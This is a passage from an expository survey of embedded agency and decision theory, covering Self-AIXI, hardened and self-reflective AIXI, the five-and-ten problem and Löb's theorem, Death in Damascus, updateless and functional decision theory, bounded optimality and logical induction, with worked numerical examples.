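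Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion. In the island example, it amounts to the agent knowing that it would swim, although it has never jumped. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition would hold except in some exotic classes of environments.

#### A counterexample for every fixed planning depth

Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture in 2025. For any fixed k, their theorem covers agents that choose the best sequence of k actions and then rely on their self-model. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1.

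A larger k may not be enough if the swim is longer. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, and the agent's self-model gives it a 90% chance of making each one instead of sinking. An agent that plans three actions ahead chooses the jump and the first two strokes, and uses its self-model to predict the other eight. It values jumping at 0.9^8 = 0.43, so it stays. An agent that plans five actions ahead would jump, because it values jumping at 0.9^6 = 0.53, but it too would stay if the swim were longer.

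The proof adapts Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. For a specially chosen universal machine, the agent starts with such a pessimistic self-model that it never tries the actions that would correct it, even though its hypotheses include the truth about both its environment and itself. The theorem does not show that every universal machine causes this failure. But the hypothesis class is the standard one, containing everything computable, so the failure cannot be attributed to an unusual class.

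Some later work does not reflect the dispute. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) relies on the convergence result in an argument about power-seeking, and describes the result as requiring only that the agent's hypotheses are broad enough.

#### Two repairs

One way to remove the off-policy condition is to let the planning depth grow without limit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that do this still come to act almost optimally by their own beliefs, but they need the long searches that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid.

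Kim and Lee keep one-step planning and add epsilon-greedy exploration at a small rate τ. Every short sequence of actions then has some chance of occurring, so the agent's predictions must also become accurate for short departures from its usual behaviour. On the island, an agent with two actions and τ = 0.01 jumps by chance about once every 200 steps. Once in the water, it swims with probability 99.5%.

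Kim and Lee's proof needs no off-policy condition, but it still assumes that the agent's own policy is in its class. Because the agent never stops acting at random, it never becomes fully optimal. Each step contributes an error of up to 2τ, so with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the remaining gap is at most 2τ / (1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, the bound is 0.02.

If a current made the crossing impossible, these random jumps would eventually drown the agent, which is the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe.

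### When something interferes with the agent's actions

AIXI does well on the island because it assumes that it will carry out its plans, but this assumption harms it when its hardware is unreliable. Wyeth gives the example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 for cleaning a safe room. For cleaning a radioactive room, it gets 1 if it behaves properly and 0 if it doesn't, and it behaves properly there only 20% of the time. A robot that runs AIXI values the radioactive room at 1, because it plans to behave properly. When it misbehaves, it learns that those actions have bad results, which it may already have known. It does not learn that it is likely to take them again, because it assumes it will take the highest-value action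 at each later step and never estimates the probability of its own actions. So it keeps choosing radioactive rooms and gets an average reward of 0.2 per room.

A robot that predicts its actions from its past actions soon expects to misbehave in the radioactive room. It then chooses the safe room and earns 0.5.

Wyeth offers this as a better example than one by Nate Soares of MIRI. In Soares's example, an agent can break into a box of prizes only by doing a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects heat from the agent's computer. Soares argued that AIXI could not understand the danger because it does not model itself as running on hardware. Wyeth replies that an AIXI-like agent that controls its own computations could learn from experience that long ones produce heat. A case where overheating changes which action the agent takes is harder.

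#### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter had earlier proposed a modification that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, this agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step. If the recorded result does not fit that choice, it attributes the difference to the environment. The agent can then learn that choosing to clean in this room often leads to damage, like any other fact about the world.

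Hardened AIXI can also compensate for a fault that always swaps two actions, such as left and right, by learning to select left in order to go right. A self-predicting agent that evaluates the actions it actually takes would select right and therefore go left. Wyeth considers the self-predicting agent's behaviour acceptable, arguing that a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants to end up taking.

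### One prior for actions and observations

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, since actions update only ζ and observations update only ξ. It is therefore still a decoupled agent, even though it has a self-model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a more direct embedding of AIXI that applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history. Each hypothesis of the resulting agent, joint AIXI, generates both the actions and the observations. An action can then change the agent's beliefs about its environment, as in evidential decision theory. Joint AIXI still plans as AIXI does, by maximising over each later action.

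The agent's own choices may not be computable, in which case no hypothesis in the class generates the true history. Wyeth and Hutter therefore examine the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions.

#### Failing to learn that the world copies

In a simple copying environment, each action is a 0 or a 1, and the agent then observes the same digit. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of observations never falls below that hypothesis's prior weight.

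Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability Joint AIXI gives to the observations falls towards zero. However long the pattern has held, the probability it gives to the next copy repeatedly falls below 1 by more than some fixed amount.

Solomonoff's mixture assigns the missing probability to the history ending, not to the wrong digit, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales its predictions for the next symbol to add up to 1, its probability for the correct observation converges to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary picks.

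Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this repair does not extend to random environments, but the question is open. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions, which must be uncomputable. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show that the agent fails in practice.

#### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines the joint prior with one-step planning and a reflective oracle, so the agent's hypothesis class includes its own behaviour. This agent, self-reflective AIXI, can learn to predict its observations and its actions. It can also treat its own choices as evidence about similar agents.

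With a reflective oracle, the choice between a joint and a separate prior makes little difference. Wyeth shows informally that each kind of prior gives every possible history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not.

Self-reflective AIXI can also learn about interference with its actions. If the interference always leaves every action at least some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimate of each action's value converges to the true value, given how the agent will actually behave afterwards. The interference serves the same purpose as Kim and Lee's random exploration, because it makes the agent try actions it would otherwise avoid.

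### Trusting one's own plans

Wyeth also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI would do almost as well as AIXI if it trusted itself enough. The claim was that, in a deterministic environment, an agent that assigns probability at least 1 − δ to the truth about both the environment and its own policy achieves a value within any chosen distance ε of the best possible, provided δ is small enough. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

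In the island example, suppose the agent is 99% sure of the truth about itself, which is that it stays on land but would swim if it were in the water. This hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 0, so when the agent calculates what would follow a jump, it can use only the other 1% of its beliefs. If those beliefs predict that it would sink, it values jumping at 0. The agent then stays on land, as its self-model predicted, and misses half of the available reward.

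A designer could remove this problem by making the agent plan all its later actions, but the agent could not then foresee that radiation might change them. The table shows what each kind of agent earns in the two examples, assuming the self-predicting agent starts with q = 0.4 on the island and has already learned how it behaves in the radioactive room.

| Agent | Island | Disaster site |
|---|---|---|
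| Plans its later actions | 1 | 0.2 |
| Predicts its later actions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An intermediate planning depth puts the agent between the two rows. A five-step planner would attempt the ten-stroke swim, but it would also count on behaving properly for its first five steps in the radioactive room. In both places the agent has a plan worth 1 if it carries it out, and it has to start the plan to learn whether it would do so.

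## Whether an agent can know its present choice while making it

The agents on the island and at the disaster site had to predict what they would do later. An agent with a self-model can also try to predict the choice it is making now. Some philosophers think this prediction is impossible or pointless, and a program's reasoning about its own source code can lead it to make a bad choice.

### Probabilities for one's own options

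The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that, in Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of the claim:

- **Weak thesis:** an agent choosing among options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1.
- **Strong thesis:** an agent choosing among options does not give them any probabilities at all.

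Levi restricts both to the choice an agent is making now. He accepts that an agent can predict its later choices, as a sophisticated chooser does.

#### The betting argument

Levi and Spohn start from the idea that an agent's probability for an event is the rate at which it would bet on that event. Someone who would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains gives rain a probability of 70%.

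Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth $4 more to her. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. The $5 gain is more than the $4 she gives up by not having white, so she buys the ticket and orders red. If the ticket instead costs $4 and pays $6, the gain is only $2, so she declines it and orders white. Both tickets cost two thirds of the prize, so a person with a fixed betting rate would treat them alike. Spohn concludes that the diner has no betting rate for her own order, and therefore no probability for it.

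Levi reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. The diner can choose her wine and her bet together. If she orders white and buys a ticket on white, she comes out ahead at any price below the prize, so her betting rate for white is 1 and her betting rate for red is 0. Levi also holds that an option she is certain not to take is not available to her, so red would not be available. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, leaving principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. He avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her own present options.

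The main answer is that betting rates are a poor measure of probability when the bet affects the event. Hájek writes in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that he is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. Likewise, offering the diner a ticket changes how likely she is to order red. She may still have a probability for ordering red, even though nobody can measure it by offering her the ticket.

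Rabinowicz describes a bet that would not interfere with the diner's choice. She agrees to either buy or sell a ticket with prize S at price C, with no idea which she will have to do, so the agreement gives her no reason to prefer either wine. If her probability of ordering red is p, buying is worth pS − C and selling is worth C − pS. One of these is negative unless C = pS, so if she follows the maximin rule, she agrees only at that price. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about which side of a bet they will take.

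He also objects that the diner might doubt whether she would really order white after buying Levi's ticket. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), replies that "buy the ticket and order white" is a single option under her control, so the doubt does not arise. If she considers the bet separately from the order, Levi argues, she is no longer deliberating about the order.

#### What the probabilities would be for

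Spohn argues more simply that an agent picks the option it likes most, however probable that option is, so probabilities for options play no part in its choice. Levi agrees that such probabilities are useless for deciding, though he accepts that an agent could have them without contradiction.

Rabinowicz answers that an agent can save effort by spending less time on options it is unlikely to choose. Hájek points out that the diner may give red wine a probability of 50% in the afternoon. On Levi's view, she loses this probability when she starts deliberating and gains a new one when she has decided, and Bayes' rule cannot produce either change. She would also lack probabilities for other events that are tied to her choice. For example, if Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he cannot have a probability for her worrying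 either. Hájek adds, following the philosopher James Joyce, that an agent has better evidence about its choice than any onlooker does, because it knows its own will.

Liu and Price think the disagreement between Joyce and Levi is largely about words. Both sides accept that a person normally answers "What will I do?" by working out what to do, not by studying herself as an observer would. Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), argues that he rebuts some weak arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the view.

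The dispute affects decision theory because some problems assign these probabilities indirectly. In Newcomb's problem, let x be the agent's probability of taking one box and q its probability that the million is there. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, then

q = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)

An agent that sets q at 0.5 has therefore also set x at 0.5. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem and so cannot show a conflict between causal and evidential decision theory.

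### When an act has probability zero

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of an outcome o given an act a, which the usual definition gives as

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it will not take action a, the numerator and denominator of this fraction are both 0, and the expected utility of a is undefined. An agent that is certain of its choice therefore cannot check that the choice is better than the alternatives.

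A logically omniscient agent will find it hard to avoid knowing its present choice. If it knows its own source code and inputs, and the code does not randomise, it already knows its action. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent with limited reasoning may have the same problem, because it may still work out what it will do.

One remedy, which Hájek favours, is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as fractions. Another is to use a prior that never assigns zero probability. Wyeth notes that self-reflective AIXI has such a prior, so reading its own source code could not make it divide by zero, but does not settle what happens when the probability of an act gets very close to zero.

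These remedies give every act a value, but the value need not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. In that case it would be insane, and other bad things would follow. The agent therefore expects a bad outcome if it goes right, so it goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

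### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program, A, that can read its own source code and the source code of its world, U. The world simply pays out the bill that A takes. A works as follows:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes the 5, U pays x, and if A takes the 10, U pays y".
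2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

Demski and Garrabrant show that A takes the 5 if the search is long enough, even though it seems obvious that A will never find such a proof and will take the 10.

Let P be the statement "if A takes the 5, U pays 5, and if A takes the 10, U pays 0". In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. The following argument uses only the source code of A and U, so A's own logic can carry it out:

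1. Suppose P has a proof that A can find.
2. A finds it and takes the 5.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true.
5. Therefore, P is true.

#### Where Löb's theorem enters

The argument shows that if P is provable, then P is true. It does not yet show that P is provable. The missing step is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Writing □P for "P is provable", it says

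□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a system of logic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. This holds for any standard system that includes enough arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, and so is "L is provable", since the system can check proofs. Together these make P provable, and by assumption P is then true. This reasoning establishes "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and P follows.

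A's logic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" by the five steps above, so it can also prove P. A eventually finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step of the proof is valid. The statement "if A takes the 10, U pays 0" is true because A does not take the 10, and A does not take the 10 because it has proved that statement. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer does not help, because a longer search lets A find the proof.

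The result depends partly on how the program is written. An agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on the one it finds would take the 10 in this simple world. But if the world is harder to predict, a spurious proof may be the shortest, because it doesn't require working out what the world does.

### Proposed repairs

#### Acting against any proof of one's own action

One repair, called the chicken rule, has the agent first look for a proof that it will not take a particular action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. If the agent's logic proves only true statements, it never finds such a proof, because it would then take the action and the proved statement would be false.

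In the five-and-ten problem, it is easy to prove that U pays 10 if A takes the 10. If the agent could also prove P, it would have a proof that A does not take the 10. It would then take the 10, so the proof would have been wrong. An agent with a reliable logic therefore cannot prove P, and takes the 10.

The repair works most clearly for an idealised agent that can check every possible proof. *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, an online proposal to drop the chicken rule, has the agent collect every proof that links one of its actions to a payoff. A commenter on the proposal warned that the problem returns if the agent stops at the first such proof, and said nobody knew whether it returns if the agent searches only proofs up to a fixed length.

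Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a case that the chicken rule does not solve. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge, which costs the agent 10, but only if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as an inconsistency in its logic. The agent then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing gets me −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would do this only if I had also proved that crossing was worthwhile, or if I had proved that I would not cross and the chicken rule applied. In both cases my logic contradicts itself.
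3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing gets me −10, it is true.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that crossing gives it −10, so it does not cross. If its logic is consistent, it could have crossed safely.

Demski objects that the agent rejects an action because taking it would be a sign of its own insanity, and that this reasoning is circular. A chess player would make a similar mistake if she rejected a queen sacrifice that she saw would force checkmate, because only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the remaining moves. One possible defence is that the agent acts only on proof, so it really would have to be inconsistent to cross. This defence does not cover an agent that uses probabilities and could cross as a calculated risk, and a version of the problem exists for such agents too.

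#### Random exploration

With epsilon-greedy exploration, an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly will sometimes take the 10 by chance and find that it gets $10.

Exploration works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule, similar to the chicken rule, that makes the agent take a different action if it is too sure which one it will take.

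An agent can still learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because it sees only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing, so the agent learns that stealing benefits it. But if it then began to steal routinely, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

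#### Treating the choice as an intervention

A causal agent can treat its choice as an intervention and calculate that U would be 10 if A's output were set to 10 from outside. This calculation does not divide by the probability of taking the 10, so it is defined even when that probability is zero.

To intervene on its own action, an agent must know where that action occurs in the world. The five-and-ten problem comes with a description of the world that marks this place, and Demski and Garrabrant consider producing such a description to be most of the work. An agent inside the world has to find the place itself. If the world contains an exact copy of the agent, the agent must also decide whether intervening on its own action changes the copy's action. That decision determines whether it cooperates with the copy.

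The output of a program that never randomises is also a mathematical fact. Supposing that A returns 10 when it actually returns 5 is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Most theories of "what would have happened if" do not cover impossible suppositions, so they do not settle which other mathematical facts would change.

### Death in Damascus

A choice can undermine itself even when every act has a positive probability. In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, a man in Damascus can stay there or travel to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city he will be in and is waiting for him there.

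Suppose survival has a utility of 100, the journey lowers utility by 10, and Death is right 99% of the time whichever city the man chooses. If x is his probability of going to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is q = 0.01 + 0.98x. Under causal decision theory, going to Aleppo is worth 100(1 − q) − 10 and staying is worth 100q.

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of going | Value of staying |
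|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2 | 10.8 |
| 45% | about 45 | about 45 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 89.2 |

Causal decision theory's recommendation here depends on x, unlike in Newcomb's problem. The more inclined the man is to go to Aleppo, the better staying looks, and vice versa. Rabinowicz takes this instability as a sign that probabilities for one's own options do play a part in deliberation.

#### Ratifiability

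Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has decided on it, no alternative has a higher expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because the second box adds $1,000 whatever the agent has decided.

In Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. If the man has decided on Aleppo, going is worth −9 and staying is worth 99. If he has decided on Damascus, staying is worth 1 and going is worth 89.

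Jeffrey's version of the test also requires the agent to allow some chance that it will not carry out its decision. The agent has to calculate what would follow if it decided on one act and then performed another. If it is certain that it carries out its decisions, this combination has probability zero and the calculation is again undefined.

#### Deliberational causal decision theory

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher, models deliberation as a gradual process. In Hájek's account, the agent does the following:

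1. Start with some probability for each option.
2. Use these probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each option.
3. Raise the probability of each option that does better than the current average, and repeat.

If the man starts with a 90% probability of going to Aleppo, staying looks much better, so the probability falls. If he starts at 10%, the probability rises. If he adjusts it in small enough steps, it settles at about 45%, where both options are worth about 45. Skyrms uses the same process to derive the equilibria of game theory from players who each maximise expected utility.

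In Frank Arntzenius's deliberational causal decision theory, an agent deliberates largely by revising its probabilities for its own options, though Levi says an agent cannot have such probabilities. A rational agent's probabilities must be in equilibrium when it finishes deliberating. They need not be close to 0 or 1, and Arntzenius treats the final probabilities as the decision itself.

The man must still end up in one of the two cities, and the theory does not determine which. Death correctly predicts where he ends up 99% of the time, so people who deliberate in this way survive about 1% of the time, and some of them also pay for the journey. An evidential agent stays in Damascus, because it expects 1 from staying and −9 from going. Randomising in a way that Death could not foresee would raise the chance of survival to 50%, but the problem as described provides no way to do this.

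### Updateless decision theory

A predictor could also tell the agent its forecast. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, no predictor can both announce a forecast and be right. Amanda Askell draws a related conclusion in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), that full information about a free agent and its situation is not always enough to predict its choice, even if the agent does not choose at random. If the agent acts as predicted in some cases, the predictor can steer it by choosing which forecast to announce. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can protect itself by choosing, to its own advantage, how it would respond to each possible forecast.

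Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, selects such a pattern. It chooses the policy π that was best by the agent's prior, before the agent observed anything:

best policy = arg max over π of Σ P(w) × u(w, π)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of possible world w, and u(w, π) is the utility of the outcome in w if the agent's policy is π. The agent then does whatever that policy prescribes for its situation. A resolute chooser keeps to a plan it has made, but an updateless agent follows the plan it would have made, even if it never had the chance to make one.

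#### Example: keeping a card secret

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory with a game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff gives him a reason to answer honestly, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks, although he cannot see her.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Average loss |
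|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low cards | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High. If she draws a Low card and considers only her present situation, she shows it and loses nothing. An updateless Alice hides it and loses 25¢, because never showing is the better policy on average.

Critics object that Alice already knows her card is Low, so she gives up 25¢ for the benefit of a version of herself who drew a High card and does not exist. Defenders reply that agents willing to do this lose less on average over the two possible draws, and that Alice would have committed to it before the game if she could.

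#### What an updateless agent must know

An updateless agent does not need a probability for its present choice, but it needs a prior that already covers every situation it might face. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an embedded agent can have one. Such an agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all its decisions.

The agent must also know how the world depends on its policy, including what Bob would infer from each policy it might have. Its source code already fixes its policy, so asking what would happen under another policy raises the five-and-ten problem again. An agent that cannot work out all the consequences of its code needs probabilities for mathematical statements, which methods such as logical induction supply. Wyeth expects a proper version of the theory to be hard to find, because the leading proposals outperform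 every fast rule of thumb only by using exponential computing time.

### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out functional decision theory in 2017. The theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function the agent computes, and the right decision is the output that would have the best results. Anything else that computes the same function, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor's simulation of it, would return the same output.

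An agent that follows the theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's simulation would then also have taken one box. It cooperates with an identical copy because the copy will then cooperate too. In Death in Damascus it stays at home, because Death will be waiting wherever the function selects and staying saves the cost of the journey.

It does not treat every correlation this way. It would pet the kitten that the evidential agents avoided, because the parasite does not compute the agent's decision function and the function's output cannot change whether the agent is infected.

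The theory requires the agent to know which function it is computing and what else in the world computes it. The agent must then work out what would happen if the function returned a different output, even though the function cannot mathematically do so. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such suppositions, so the theory does not solve the five-and-ten problem.

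The philosopher William MacAskill raised two objections in 2019, one of which is a case called Bomb. An agent must take the left box or the right box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that the agent would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying it predicted that the agent would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left box.

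Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though this kills the agent, because an agent whose function returns "left" on reading such a note would almost never find a bomb and would save $100 in nearly every case. MacAskill considers taking the left box plainly irrational for someone who knows that the bomb is there. Defenders reply that the case describes an almost impossible error by the predictor, and that a policy should not be judged by its result in that case alone.

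His other objection is that physics may not determine which function an object computes. Suppose two calculators run the same internal process, but their makers use opposite conventions for the minus sign. Whether they compute the same function depends on how people read the displays. If the same is true of an agent and a predictor's model of it, the recommended choice could depend on an arbitrary interpretation.

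## Agents that cannot work out everything their knowledge implies

The agent in the five-and-ten problem can keep searching until it finds a proof, but most agents have to act before they have finished reasoning. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that economists should take this into account, because people have neither the time nor the ability to compare every option. The study of how agents with such limits decide, or should decide, became known as bounded rationality.

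In Simon's best-known model, which he called satisficing, a person considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches a preset "aspiration level". For example, a homeowner might accept the first offer above $300,000. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, describes a simulated contest in which a satisficing method did at least as well as more sophisticated statistical ones. Das infers that the simple method either involved better reasoning or had useful information about its environment built in. He objects that such methods come with no general test of which one an agent should use.

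### What logical omniscience requires

A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of its information. Bayesian agents are logically omniscient because their probabilities must follow the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A Bayesian agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

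*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two reasons why someone might not know the output of a familiar program. If she hasn't seen the program's input, she needs to observe it, and she can use Bayes' rule to learn from what she sees. If she knows the input but hasn't worked through the program, she only needs to think longer. Bayes' rule does not cover this second case, because it assumes that she has already done the thinking.

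### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), criticise the usual response to this problem in artificial intelligence, which was to design programs that would find the best action eventually. A chess program of this kind might choose the right move but take 10^50 times too long. They propose looking for the best program instead of the best action:

best program = arg max over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

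Here M is a particular machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average utility of running program l on M in those environments. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program in L(M) with the highest V.

Some program always meets this standard, because M can run only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess.

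#### Example: how long to read an address

Russell and Subramanian apply their theory to a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters. A neural network that runs for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). Suppose a correct reading is worth 1 and each second of computing reduces the total value by 0.05.

| Seconds | Chance of a correct reading | Value after the cost of time |
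|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.77 |

The machine should stop after three seconds, because a fourth would add only 0.04 to the value of the reading, while the delay would subtract 0.05. If each second of delay subtracted 0.01, the machine should use a five-second network, and if each subtracted 0.2, it should use a two-second one.

The best program may be more complicated if the machine doesn't know how long it has. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine must use the best answer it has when the letter arrives. The best single network, to the nearest second, takes two seconds and is worth 0.67 on average. Running a one-second network and then a three-second one is worth 0.74, because the machine has a rough answer ready if the letter comes early. In Russell and Subramanian's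 simulations, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

#### The regress objection

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. Das attributes a version of this objection to the economist John Conlisk. If solving a problem P uses resources, an agent should solve a larger problem F(P) that accounts for the resources used in deliberation. But solving F(P) uses resources too, so the agent should solve F(F(P)), and so on without end.

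Russell replies that the agent does not have to solve any of these problems. The designer chooses the agent's program, including a rule for when to stop, and the agent follows it. The mail sorter runs its networks in a fixed order and does not compute whether that order is a good one. The designer must still decide when to stop looking for a better program, but does this once for a machine that may sort millions of letters.

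#### What the designer has to know

A bounded-optimal agent may have no model of its environment and no representation of its utility function. The designer needs both, and must also know the machine's speed and the probability of each environment. Das concludes that bounded optimality shifts the burden of rationality from the agent to the designer. He expects the best program for any reasonably complex problem to be extremely hard to design, and thinks it might also be hard to prove that a program is the best.

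The designer can learn some of this from data. Russell and Subramanian consider a learning algorithm that finds one decision procedure for each possible running time. If each procedure's quality is within 0.02 of the best for its running time and is estimated to within 0.01, the finished program is at most 0.04 worse than the bounded-optimal one. Their proof still assumes the designer knows the running times and how likely each deadline is.

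An agent's limits can also change what is rational for others. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two players face this game a fixed number of times. The only equilibrium is for both to defect every time if they can reason without limit, but if both have a small enough memory, there is an equilibrium in which they almost always cooperate.

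### Logical induction

Bounded optimality does not specify what an agent should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished. Garrabrant and colleagues treat such beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The market works as follows:

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every statement.
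2. A separate process slowly publishes proved theorems, as mathematicians might add checked proofs to a database.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. An efficient trader is one whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. "Possible" here means consistent with the logical relations among the theorems published so far.

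A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 and will make 50 cents a day forever after. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so the inductor's price for the statement must approach $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be a logical inductor. They require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change, so a trader that would buy at one price and sell at another does neither at some price in between. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it looks for prices at which that trader cannot make a profit.

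A logical inductor often learns a pattern before anyone can check the individual cases. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being a 7. If an efficient method generates a list of programs that all eventually stop, it learns to assign a high probability to each one stopping, even when running them would take far longer than the time it has.

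#### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

The statement "on day n, the price of this statement will be below 80 cents" is true, and a share in it is worth $1, if the price that day is below 80 cents. Otherwise the share is worth nothing. As n grows, the inductor's prices for such statements approach 80 cents, and get so close that efficient traders cannot tell whether a price will be below 80 cents. The inductor can therefore hold reasonable beliefs about itself without contradiction.

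It also comes to trust its later beliefs. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that the inductor could eventually calculate, and write Eₙ(X) for its estimate on day n. For any efficiently generated sequence of such quantities and any later day m that it can easily compute from n,

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ( Eₘ(Xₙ) )

The inductor's current estimate of a statement's probability and the estimate it expects to have later grow closer as n, the current day, increases. If the inductor thinks that by day m it is equally likely to consider a statement 90% or 30% probable, it should already consider the statement 60% probable. A related theorem shows that the inductor does not expect its later estimates to be systematically too high or too low in particular cases, such as when the later estimate is above 0.7.

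An ordinary Bayesian agent trusts its later beliefs when it expects to make new observations. Logical induction extends this trust to beliefs that change because the agent has thought for longer.

#### Limits of the theory

These guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor whose beliefs on day 23 were all replaced with zeros would still satisfy the definition. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do nor a useful estimate of how much computation it needs for a given task.

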